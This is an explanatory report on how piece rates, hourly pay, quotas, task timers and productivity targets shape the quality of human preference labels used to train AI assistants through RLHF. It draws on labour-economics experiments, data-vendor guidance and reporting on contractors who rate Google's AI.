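# How pay, time pressure and fatigue affect the quality of human preference labels for AI training

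## How pay and working time reach a preference label

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments of quality, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a person reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. This record is a preference label. People paid to give these labels are raters, also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers. Many work through a data vendor, a company that hires them and sells their labels to AI developers. The method is still in use. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks the policies of online platforms, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

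Suppose a user asks whether to pay off a student loan early or put the money into a pension, and a rater compares two answers of about 600 words each. The first is plain and correct. The second has headings, bullet points and a confident tone, but makes one false claim about tax in its fourth paragraph. The rater earns $1.50 for each finished comparison and has a ten-minute limit. Reading both answers at 240 words a minute takes five minutes, and looking up the tax rule takes five more. A rater who does both completes six comparisons an hour and earns $9, while one who skims for three minutes completes twenty and earns $30.

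The example is hypothetical, but the arithmetic holds for any piece rate, meaning a fixed payment per finished task. Unless somebody checks the work, a rater's effective hourly wage (earnings per hour actually worked) rises as they take less care. Hourly pay removes that incentive but not the timer, and a tired rater may skim under either scheme. The label is a single click in every case, so it doesn't show how carefully the rater read.

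### From the label to the assistant

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the training in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then use preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. In that last stage, the reward model scores new answers that no rater has read, so a habit that raters share can influence those answers.

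The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.39 gives 80% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Raters often supply more detail than the formula uses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five- or eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of one answer before training the reward model.

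The formula does not require either answer to be right. If 80 out of 100 careful people would prefer answer 1, the proper lead is 1.39, and the other 20 have made no mistake. Careless labels are therefore hard to spot, because a label that goes against the majority may come from somebody who read both answers closely and preferred the other one.

### The careful share

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, proposed a simple model of a rater who does not always pay attention. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers answer 1. With probability η the rater judges the comparison properly, and otherwise flips a coin. This η is the careful share, and the recorded preference rate becomes

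ηp + (1 − η)/2

With p = 0.8 and η = 0.7, the careful labels contribute 0.56 and the coin flips 0.15, for a total of 0.71. A reward model that fits those labels exactly will give answer 1 a lead of 0.90 instead of the correct 1.39. Collecting more labels at the same η would not correct this error, because the total would still be 0.71.

The model is crude because it applies one η to every comparison, although people presumably put less effort into the long and dull ones, and because it treats attention as all or nothing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also presents an alternative in which low effort shrinks the difference in scores, as if the rater noticed less of whatever separates the two answers. The two versions give different results on easy comparisons. If 98% of careful raters would choose the same answer, a rater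 with η = 0.7 chooses it only 84% of the time in the first version, because a coin flip is no more accurate on an easy pair than on a hard one. If low effort instead shrinks the score difference to 70% of its size, the rater chooses that answer 94% of the time. A rater who skims probably resembles the second version more, and would then do rather well on any test made of easy items.

### Random and directional error

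Labels chosen by coin flip add random error, which is unrelated to the content of the answers. This error pulls the recorded preference rate toward one half but never past it, so with enough labels, the answer that careful raters prefer still gets the majority. Directional error favors one kind of answer over another, and it can change which answer gets the majority.

Suppose hurried raters choose by a surface cue rather than at random. A surface cue is a feature that is quick to see but only loosely tied to quality, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. If careful raters prefer the plain, correct answer about the student loan 60% of the time, hurried raters choose it 10% of the time, and η is still 0.7, the recorded rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.45. Most labels now favor the false answer, so the reward model learns to score it higher.

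Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar argument about raters in distress. If working conditions make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer in a fifth of all labels, the overall rate of choosing it rises by 3 points, and buying more labels doesn't remove the shift. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in preference labels. The same argument applies to haste. Raters at one vendor may well work under the same pay rates and timers, so there is little reason to expect their shortcuts to cancel out.

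Raters made errors in a consistent direction in a related task, scoring the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Excluding the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Randomness could explain part of the 13-point gap, because random scores on a bounded scale pull a high average toward the middle.

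### Measuring quality when people may disagree

Without a correct label for each comparison, a developer has to assess raters indirectly. The developer can compare a rater's labels with an expert's or with other raters', measure self-consistency (how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same comparison again), or mix in golden questions, which have a known or agreed answer. The table shows what the careful-share model predicts for each method on a comparison where 80% of careful people (the expert included) prefer answer 1. The predictions assume that an attentive rater repeats nine labels out of ten and that 98% of careful people get the golden question right.

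| Measure | Always careful (η = 1) | Careful on 70% (η = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a careful expert | 68% | 63% |
| Agreement between two such raters | 68% | 59% |
| Self-consistency | 90% | 78% |
| Correct on a golden question | 98% | 84% |

A rater who guesses on three comparisons in ten agrees with an expert only five percentage points less often than a careful rater does, because even two careful people disagree on a third of such pairs. With 100 checked labels, chance alone shifts the agreement rate by about that much. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, a company would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, which costs about as much as having the experts do the labeling themselves.

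Measuring agreement between raters doesn't require an expert, but the result depends heavily on how researchers count ties. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited in *MindTailor* (2026), found that people agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% without them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where raters compared research ideas, two people gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and chose opposite sides in 10%. In the other 46%, one person called a tie and the other picked a side.

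Low agreement does not necessarily mean that raters were careless. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed on 56% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, although all of them had passed both attention checks. Raters can also agree often without judging carefully, for example if they both pick the longer answer.

Researchers often measure agreement with κ, a statistic that corrects for chance. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by guessing and 1 when they always agree. κ does not show what kind of error is present, as Reidsma and Carletta (2008) demonstrated by simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They corrupted the labels of artificial data with five categories, sometimes at random and sometimes by overusing one category, and trained a neural network on the corrupted data. The network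 could learn the true pattern despite random errors, even when κ was very low. When one category was overused, the network learned the overuse as if it were real, and its test scores overstated its performance because the test labels contained the same error. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, this happened even with κ above 0.8, a level that many in the field took as proof of good data.

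Self-consistency avoids the problem of differing tastes, because it compares raters only with themselves. The most direct evidence on AI answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study that paid people $14 an hour to compare answers to their own past chatbot queries. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If ties are ignored, the careful-share model can explain the 68% in two ways, and the repeat rate alone is not enough to tell them apart. The raters may have attended to only 36% of the pairs and never changed their minds on those, or they may have attended to every pair and changed their minds on 32%.

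It also misses stable habits. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same is true of a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive".

Golden questions test raters against known answers, much like an exam. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that these answers must be nearly certain, because when opinion is evenly split, an honest judgment can't be distinguished from a guess. They also argue that golden questions must resemble the ordinary items so that raters treat them the same way. In their test with 90 raters, golden questions from real preference data separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than items containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". But questions with nearly certain answers are also easy, so passing them doesn't show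 that a rater judges harder items reliably. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were. They gave the expected top score in 46 of 48 checks with identical responses, but when they saw ordinary pairs a second time, they repeated their exact score for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases. A rater who always prefers the longer response will also pass every golden question whose better response is longer.

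Combining measures helps somewhat to distinguish difficult items from careless work. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) suggests reading raters' self-consistency together with their agreement with each other. Raters who agree with themselves but not with each other probably hold different views. If both figures are low, the items are ambiguous or the work is poor. In the study, 16 raters labelled 200 disputed items twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks such as spotting offensive language. They agreed with each other 67% of the time and with themselves 74%. But when experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications did not match the pattern of agreement. Difficulty and carelessness are still hard to tell apart in data of this kind, and the surest way to separate them is to change the pay or the time allowed and see whether the labels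 change.

### From working conditions to the reward model

Pay and time limits affect labels by changing how much of each answer raters read, whether they check claims, and what they rely on when they don't read or check. Fatigue and the comparisons a rater has just made affect the same behavior, even when the pay is fair. This behavior determines how much error the labels contain and whether the errors are biased in one direction. The reward model learns from the labels, errors included, and the assistant learns from the reward model.

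Few people outside the companies can observe this whole chain. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Many of the experiments on pay, speed and fatigue therefore used other tasks, such as sorting short texts into categories. Those tasks often have a right answer, so experimenters can count mistakes. They can't do this directly for comparisons on which careful people disagree. The tasks also tend to take seconds, while reading two long answers takes minutes. Experiments on short items can show that pay or a deadline affects raters, but the size of the effect may be quite different when raters compare long answers.

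## Payment by the task, by the hour and by quota

### What each scheme rewards

Suppose a comparison takes 12 minutes to judge carefully and 4 minutes to skim. At a piece rate of $3 per comparison, a careful rater finishes five an hour and earns $15, while a rater who skims finishes fifteen and earns $45. At a wage of $15 an hour, both earn the same. Raters paid by the batch get nothing until they complete a set number of comparisons. If a batch of ten pays $30, a careful rater finishes it in two hours and a rater who skims finishes it in forty minutes, so each earns as much per hour as under the piece rate.

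| Scheme | Careful rater earns per hour | Skimming rater earns per hour | Wage cost of a careful label | Wage cost of a skimmed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per comparison | $15 | $45 | $3 | $3 |
| $15 per hour | $15 | $15 | $3 | $1 |
| $30 per finished batch of ten | $15 | $45 | $3 | $3 |

A rater who skims keeps the whole gain under the piece rate, but under hourly pay the gain goes to the employer, whose cost per label falls from $3 to $1. Raters on hourly pay therefore have no financial reason to hurry, but they also have none to take care or even to keep working, since they still earn $15 an hour if they spend half of it on the phone.

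By the same arithmetic, a vendor that pays by the label and refuses to pay for any skimmed label it catches would have to catch two out of three before skimming paid no better than careful work. That is difficult, because a rater who skims will often choose the same answer as a careful one. The threat of dismissal is a stronger deterrent, because a dismissed rater also loses all later earnings.

### Paying for what an employer can count

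Employers face what economists call moral hazard when they can't observe effort and workers don't bear the consequences of slacking. The standard remedy is a piece rate, which pays for output and works well as long as countable output is all the employer wants. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying for those parts draws effort away from the others. This would explain why many employers pay a flat wage even where they could easily count output. Preference labeling closely fits the kind of job they described, because software counts the labels but nobody observes how carefully the labelers read.

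Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, put the argument into a small model. A worker chooses how much effort to spend on quantity (x) and on quality (y), each measured from the level the worker would choose for the satisfaction of the work alone. The cost of this effort to the worker is

½(x² + y² + xy)

The last term makes each kind of effort more costly the more the worker already spends on the other. The employer pays b for each unit of quantity. Poor work brings a fine if the employer notices it, and each unit of effort on quality lowers the expected fine by m. The worker then does best by choosing

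x = (4b − 2m)/3 and y = (4m − 2b)/3

If the piece rate, b, and the amount of checking, m, are both 1, then the effort on quantity, x, and the extra effort on quality, y, are both two thirds. Doubling b alone raises x to 2 and cuts y to zero. Doubling m as well brings x and y to four thirds each, so an employer who raises a piece rate can protect quality by checking more.

The trade-off comes entirely from the xy term. Without it, x would equal b and y would equal m, and the piece rate would have no effect on quality. In preference labeling, the two kinds of effort compete directly for time, since a labeler who stops to look up a tax rule has less time for the next comparison.

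The evidence for this prediction is mixed, partly because it is hard to test in real workplaces. A researcher needs good data on quality, but a firm with such data can usually avoid the problem by paying for quality directly or penalizing poor work. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues list several field studies that found a loss of quality under piece rates and several that found none.

Their own experiment went against the prediction. They hired temporary workers for two days to pack letters for a charity appeal, paying 35 of them a flat $9 an hour and 31 of them $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Output was about the same, at 14 and 13 envelopes an hour, but the piece-rate workers made fewer mistakes. They made 0.3 critical errors per hundred envelopes, such as putting a letter in an envelope addressed to another household, compared with 3.4 for the flat-rate workers. In a tedious address log,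 they made 20 mistakes per hundred, compared with 49. The difference in log mistakes is statistically strong, while the difference in critical errors is borderline after adjustment for the day and the workers' backgrounds.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that the workers took the piece rate as a sign of closer checking. Temporary staff don't know how closely an employer will check their work, but one who counts envelopes probably looks inside them too. In terms of the model, the piece rate raised the workers' estimate of m as well as b. The piece-rate group also earned about $1.60 an hour more, so they might have been repaying generosity. After two further experiments, the researchers concluded that the inference about checking was the better explanation.

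New raters may reason in the same way during their first days on a project. After some months they will have a fair idea of which mistakes go unnoticed, and Holmström and Milgrom's prediction should then apply more strongly. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study that did find a trade-off between quantity and quality. The workers in that study had been with the firm long enough to learn how well it could monitor their work.

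### Three schemes at similar hourly earnings

A comparison of payment schemes can mislead if one of them pays better. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) tried to make the schemes pay equally well. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to search for planets around distant stars. Each task showed a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days. A planet passing in front of its star dims it slightly for some hours, and workers drew a box around every dip that looked like the result of a planet passing.

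The task has a known answer because the researchers used 250 graphs into which astronomers had inserted artificial dips, mixed with 750 graphs that had no known planet. Some dips were five times as deep as the typical noise in the graph, and others were no deeper than the noise. The task is also effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces better work, because a worker who zooms in and looks longer can generally find more dips.

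The researchers randomly assigned each worker to payment per graph, per minute or per mark, and a banner showed the worker's earnings so far. None of the payments depended on accuracy. To prevent the most obvious abuses, the software required at least five seconds per graph, allowed no more than eight marks on each and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Workers could stop at any time, and the session ended after one hour or 200 graphs.

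The researchers needed two attempts to match hourly earnings across the payment schemes. In a pilot, they set the rates so that people who worked like the unpaid volunteers of an existing astronomy project would earn $4.80 an hour under any scheme. The paid workers were much faster than the volunteers, earning about $8 an hour when paid per graph and $11 when paid per mark, and a few made more than $30. The researchers then cut both rates and reran the experiment with 356 new workers, who completed more than 17,000 graphs.

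| | Paid per mark ($0.0197) | Paid per graph ($0.0331) | Paid per minute ($0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 118 | 121 | 117 |
| Hourly earnings | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 28.0 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Marks per graph | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Precision | 0.635 | 0.660 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.485 | 0.454 | 0.497 |
| Share of time inactive | 10.1% | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| Median session (min:sec) | 9:04 | 15:08 | 18:05 |

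Precision is the share of a worker's marks that fall on a real dip, and recall is the share of real dips that the worker marks. Workers paid by the minute did best on both. They spent 62% more time on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and they seem to have worked for most of the extra time. If the extra time had the same inactive share as the rest, about three of the thirteen extra seconds were idle. The measure of inactivity counts only pauses of 30 seconds or more, so it misses shorter lapses.

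The accuracy gains are modest for so much extra time. Workers paid by the graph completed about 169 graphs an hour, compared with 104, so they found nearly 50% more dips per hour even with lower recall. They also cost less, at 3.3 cents a graph compared with 4.6. An astronomer could use the savings to have more people look at each graph.

Whether that would be a good bargain depends on which dips the faster workers missed. On the hardest graphs, workers paid by the graph had by far the lowest recall, and their precision also fell the most as the graphs got harder. If hurried workers all miss the same faint dips, adding more of them will help little. Similarly, if raters stop reading a long answer after the second paragraph, buying more labels from them will not catch a false claim in the fourth.

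Workers paid per mark drew 41% more marks than workers paid by the minute, and a smaller share of those marks was right. Yet on the hardest graphs they found more of the real dips than workers paid by the graph did, presumably because they marked anything doubtful. Even an honest worker who can't tell whether a wobble in the line is a planet may be swayed by a small payment for saying yes. A vendor that paid raters for each error they flagged in an answer would probably see a similar effect.

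The comparison is imperfect because hourly pay was only roughly matched, with workers paid by the graph earning 16% more than the other two groups. Workers also chose when to stop, so those who carried on longest supplied more of the data, and the type of worker who did so may have differed between schemes. The statistical tests are clearest for speed, which differed between all three groups, and for precision, which was higher with payment by the minute than with payment by the mark.

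None of the groups behaved as badly as its incentives allowed. People paid by the minute could have sat almost idle, and people paid by the graph could have clicked through a graph every five seconds. In the exit survey, many said they had stopped because they doubted the quality of their work. Some feared the researchers would reject it, which would have cost them the payment and lowered the approval rating that gives access to other tasks. Others did not want to hand in bad data. Mao and colleagues therefore measured the effect of payment schemes on workers who believed somebody might check their work. The differences between schemes could well be larger under looser control.

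The difference in speed is the finding most likely to carry over to preference labels. Raters also compare two long answers better when they put in more effort, at least where one answer contains a mistake that takes time to find, and a rater on a piece rate has the same reason to move on. The size of the effect is much less certain, because skimming two long answers saves far more time than hurrying over a graph. Errors in judging which answer is better don't divide into missed dips and false marks, so the differences in precision and recall have no direct equivalent.

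### Higher piece rates and payment by the batch

In 2009, the researchers Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk to test whether higher piece rates improve the quality of work. Workers on higher rates did more tasks but did them no better. They received a fixed amount for each finished task and could do as many as they liked. According to *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, workers put images in order in one task and looked for words hidden among letters in the other.

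Part of the reason is that a higher piece rate gives raters more reason to do another task but no more reason to do the current one well. It may even increase the pay they lose by being careful. If the rate in the opening example doubles to $6, a careful rater's hourly wage rises from $15 to $30 and a skimming rater's from $45 to $90, so the careful rater gives up $60 an hour instead of $30.

Mason and Watts called their explanation anchoring. Workers seemed to judge what the work was worth by the rate they were offered. Those who were paid more also thought their work deserved more, so they felt no better treated than the others and were no more motivated. In a survey after the task, the pay workers considered appropriate rose with the pay they received and was always somewhat higher, which is consistent with this explanation.

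The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Mason and Watts compared the piece rate with a quota, which paid workers only after they had completed a whole bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less money. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, workers also put in more effort and completed more tasks under the quota than under the piece rate.

A bundle should keep people working because someone who stops after eight items out of ten earns nothing, whereas someone on a piece rate can leave at any point with the money earned so far. It is less clear why a bundle would also improve the work, but the type of task probably helped. If a word puzzle counts as finished only when the worker has found the words in it, the payment rule includes a test of quality. Preference labeling has no such test, because a rater can complete a batch of ten comparisons with ten clicks, however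 little they have read. A bundle would still press raters to finish the batch, so one who is tired by the seventh comparison would have good reason to rush the last three.

The word "quota" can also be confusing because workplaces use it differently. In Mason and Watts's experiment, a quota set how much work earned a payment, and workers could take as long as they needed. A vendor's productivity target sets the speed of work, by requiring a number of tasks per hour or day or an average time per task. Under the experiment's kind of quota, a careful rater who needs two hours for ten comparisons would collect the full $30 for a batch. Under a target of ten comparisons an hour, the same rater would fall short every hour and might lose the job. The quota's success in the experiment is therefore not evidence for productivity targets.

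### The case for piece rates

The best-known evidence for piece rates comes from *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996), a study of the Safelite Glass Corporation, which moved its car windshield installers from hourly wages to a piece rate during 1994 and 1995. Installers received about $20 per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum of around $11 an hour. The records cover more than 3,000 installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both schemes.

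Output per installer rose by 36% after adjustment for the month and year. Installers who stayed through the change fitted about 20% more windshields. Much of the remaining gain came from a change in the workforce, as the most productive installers became less likely to leave. Pay for a given worker rose by just under 10%. In the later published version, Lazear (2000) put the total gain at 44% and reported that profits had also risen.

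The gain was so large partly because installers had a lot of slack. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a case study by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, the company's chief executive observes that installers fitted two and a half windshields in an eight-hour day, though each took an hour, not counting travel, and asks what they did with the rest of their time. A piece rate can remove this kind of slack without making anyone work less carefully.

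Safelite also had a way of protecting quality that vendors of preference labels lack. A badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company knows who installed it. Under one arrangement, that installer had to replace it without pay and buy the new glass. Under another, a random colleague did the repair, also without pay, and coworkers complained to installers who caused too many repairs. A careless preference label, however, is used with many thousands of others to train a reward model, so if the finished assistant favors confident mistakes, nobody can trace this to the rater who skimmed a particular pair.

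Lazear acknowledged that his result had limits. He wrote that the case for piece rates was especially strong at Safelite, where output was easy to measure and blame was easy to assign. He thought firms that keep paying by the hour presumably have reasons, including lower monitoring costs and perhaps better quality.

A more recent experiment used work closer to data labeling. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, hired 3,030 people through the online platform Prolific to type out handwritten sentences for five minutes. Everyone received $1, equivalent to $12 an hour. A control group also earned 3 cents for each correct sentence. The others could choose between that piece rate and a fixed sum, which varied at random from $1.20 to $21 an hour. Some of them accepted one of the lower fixed sums. Before they began typing, Herbst raised the pay of a random half of this group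 to match the highest offer.

People who choose hourly pay may produce less because the incentive is gone, or because slower people prefer hourly pay. Herbst could estimate the first effect separately because chance decided how attractive the hourly offer was. Hourly pay reduced output by 6.4% of the average, or somewhat under 5% with the fullest adjustment for workers' backgrounds.

Higher hourly offers also attracted more productive workers. Among people who were all eventually paid $21 an hour, those who had accepted an offer of $3 or less produced typing worth $5.65 an hour, while those who had accepted an offer of $10.80 or more produced $7.47. A 10% higher hourly offer attracted workers who were about 1.6% more productive at the margin. Raising workers' pay after they had accepted an offer made no detectable difference to their output.

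Output in these results means the number of sentences people finished, including those with errors. On average, people finished 21.98 sentences, of which 17.79 were free of errors, so about one in five contained a mistake. The piece rate paid only for correct sentences, but the output measure values every finished sentence at 3 cents. The 6.4% difference is therefore in how much people typed, and it doesn't measure their accuracy. If hourly pay had raised the share of correct sentences from 81% to about 86%, the number of correct sentences would not have fallen.

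There are other reasons why the result doesn't settle whether raters should be paid by the hour. The software checked each sentence as it came in and showed a running score, so the piece rate already included a reward for accuracy. Five minutes is also too short for anyone to get bored and lose focus, so the loss from hourly pay could be larger over a full day, as the windshield results suggest. On the other hand, paying 6% more per label is reasonable for a vendor if the rater then reads both answers properly.

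### What data vendors advise

Data vendors disagree about how to pay raters, but two of them, Mercor and micro1, generally recommend hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. Mercor warns that people paid by the task rush through instructions and do the minimum needed to avoid discipline. It argues that retraining a model on poor data costs far more than a small saving per label is worth. micro1 adds that paying by the task discourages raters from asking questions or rereading the guidelines, because they aren't paid for that time.

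According to Mercor, paying the same for every task also leads raters to pick the short, easy ones and skip the rest. At $3 per comparison, a rater earns $9 an hour on comparisons that take 20 minutes and $30 an hour on those that take 6, so even a conscientious rater has reason to prefer the shorter ones. Unless the vendor assigns comparisons and forbids skipping, the reward model's training data will include too few long or difficult cases, even if every label is careful. Paying more for difficult comparisons would help, but somebody has to judge the difficulty first, and Mercor expects disputes over it.

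The vendor Pareto argues the opposite in its guide, *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?* It says that payment per task attracts the best people, because an hourly wage gives experts nothing extra for working fast without losing accuracy, and that it removes the temptation to work slowly to be paid for more hours. The guide refers to a survey in which expert labelers strongly preferred payment per task, but gives neither the number of people asked nor any measurements of their accuracy. The more productive of Herbst's typists tended to turn down low hourly offers, which gives some support to the first claim. However, they accepted higher offers more readily, so a vendor could also attract them with a better hourly wage.

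There is less disagreement about which type of work suits each kind of pay. Pareto accepts in its guide that hourly pay suits tasks that are complex, unpredictable or still changing, and people who are still learning the job. Its example of work that suits payment per task is marking up images. Comparing long answers on unfamiliar subjects, under guidelines that a developer revises every few weeks, looks much more like the work that suits hourly pay.

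All three companies have a commercial interest in the question, and none backs its advice with an experiment. Mercor takes a percentage of what the raters earn, and micro1 bills its clients for hours worked. Under such contracts, the vendor earns more when raters work slowly, whether or not they work carefully. A vendor with a 30% fee would make $900 on a thousand comparisons at 12 minutes each and $15 an hour, but only $300 if the raters took 4 minutes. Mercor concedes that vendors may recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the work requires.

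Mercor also discusses mixed schemes, which can reintroduce the incentives they are meant to remove. One option is hourly pay with a maximum paid time per task. If the rate is $15 an hour and the maximum is 10 minutes, a rater who spends 12 minutes on a comparison is paid for only 10 and earns $12.50 an hour, while a rater who skims still earns the full $15. Another option is an hourly wage plus a small bonus for each finished task, which Mercor says may need a quality requirement to stop people from rushing. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) studies bonuses for accuracy, a more direct approach where somebody can establish the right answer.

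A client may pay the vendor by the task while the vendor pays the rater by the hour, an arrangement that micro1 describes as common. Suppose the client pays $4 per comparison and the rater earns $15 an hour. If the rater judges carefully and takes 12 minutes per comparison, the vendor takes in $20 an hour and keeps $5 after wages. If the rater skims and takes 4 minutes, the vendor takes in $60 and keeps $45. The vendor therefore profits from faster work, even though hourly pay gives the rater no reason to hurry.

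Raters paid by the hour can still be pressed to work fast when the developer pays their vendor by the task, and the developer may not realize it. According to micro1, payment by the task gives vendors a strong incentive to tell their staff to finish tasks as fast as possible and to stretch the quality terms of the contract. It advises clients who pay this way to ask how the raters are paid. Clients also need to know the vendor's rules on working speed, since a manager can impose a timer or a productivity target on raters paid by the hour.

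## Time limits and productivity targets at AI data vendors

### How a target changes hourly pay

A rater on $15 an hour who needs 12 minutes to judge a comparison carefully, or 4 minutes to skim it, loses no money by being careful. That changes if the vendor sets a productivity target, say an average of 6 minutes per comparison, and removes people who miss it. A rater who judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and skims the rest will need, in minutes per comparison,

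12η + 4(1 − η) = 4 + 8η

With a target average of 6 minutes per comparison, the rater can judge only a quarter of the comparisons carefully. A target of 8 minutes allows half, and a target of 10 minutes allows three quarters. Real raters probably read everything a bit faster instead of dividing their work this way, but their total time is the same.

The wage stays at $15 an hour throughout, so the pressure comes from the risk of losing the job. If the rater works 29 paid hours a week and would need four weeks to find similar work, losing the job costs $1,740. If a week of missed targets raises the chance of that by ten percentage points, careful work costs the rater an expected $174, or $6 for every hour worked that week. The risk therefore encourages speed much as a piece rate does, except that a rater who already averages 6 minutes per comparison has no reason to go faster.

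A vendor can also put a timer on each task instead of setting an average, which matters when comparisons vary in length. Suppose half of them take 4 minutes to judge carefully and half take 20. An average of 12 minutes leaves enough time for all of them, because the rater saves time on the short ones. A 12-minute timer cuts off every long comparison, because the rater can't carry over unused minutes from the short ones.

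### Raters of Google's AI

Much of the reporting on time limits concerns people who rate Google's AI products while working for other companies. In the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) described the work behind Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Six people then working on Google contracts said their workload had grown over the previous year and their tasks had become more complex. Documents Bloomberg obtained showed limits as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Some of the contractors, who worked for vendors including Appen and Accenture, earned as little as $14 an hour.

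A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs the full three minutes to read 720 words, which leaves no time to look anything up. The answers covered subjects as serious as medication doses and state laws. At least some of the work was preference labeling, since one Appen rater had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. The three-minute figure is better evidence than most because it comes from documents, but it is the shortest limit and may not be typical.

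The guidelines also told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and didn't require them to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. A rater who missed a false claim may therefore have followed the instructions exactly. In such cases the error comes from the task's design, and a more conscientious rater might not have prevented it.

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, had warned Congress in a letter that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Accenture said it doesn't comment on work for clients.

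Google also replied that some of these workers may have been judging tone or presentation, and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". The ratings could still have an indirect effect, because preference labels normally affect an assistant through a reward model. It is unclear whether Google used these ratings that way, and the raters said they didn't know where their feedback went.

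GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to Fraizer (2025) in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, published in The Nation. In September 2025, the Guardian spoke to ten GlobalLogic raters, one of whom said the task timer had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Wired reported five-minute timers and threats of dismissal the same month.

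Whether a shorter time limit is too short depends on how long the task takes to do well. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 mostly removes idle time if the task takes 12 minutes, but if it takes 20, the rater has a quarter less time than needed. In the reports, raters say they had too little time. Their view is useful because they know the tasks, but nobody timed careful work on the same items.

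Fraizer reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic also had to maintain 97% accuracy while managers restricted the questions they could ask each other. Combining speed targets with strict checks could in theory protect quality, as in the model where an employer raises the piece rate and the amount of checking together, but a 97% target makes sense only for items with a settled answer. If 80% of careful people prefer one of two answers, a careful rater will match the majority only 80% of the time. Raters who must reach 97% on such comparisons have to guess what the reviewer would choose.

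GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about issues including pay discrepancies.

### A survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), released on September 30, provides the broadest evidence. Between April and July 2025, a union of Google workers and contractors (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They included people who compare search results, moderate content and write text, so the results don't describe preference labeling alone.

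Many of these vendors set an average estimated time (AET) for each kind of task. Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had to meet one, and more than half of them felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the AET, and 33% did so frequently every week.

The sample was not random. The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to fill it in. If raters who found the AETs too short were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up half of the respondents even if they were only a quarter of the workforce. The report also contains small errors, such as calling 31% "nearly a quarter". Its figures are good evidence that many raters work under time targets they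 consider too short, but they can't show how common this is across the industry.

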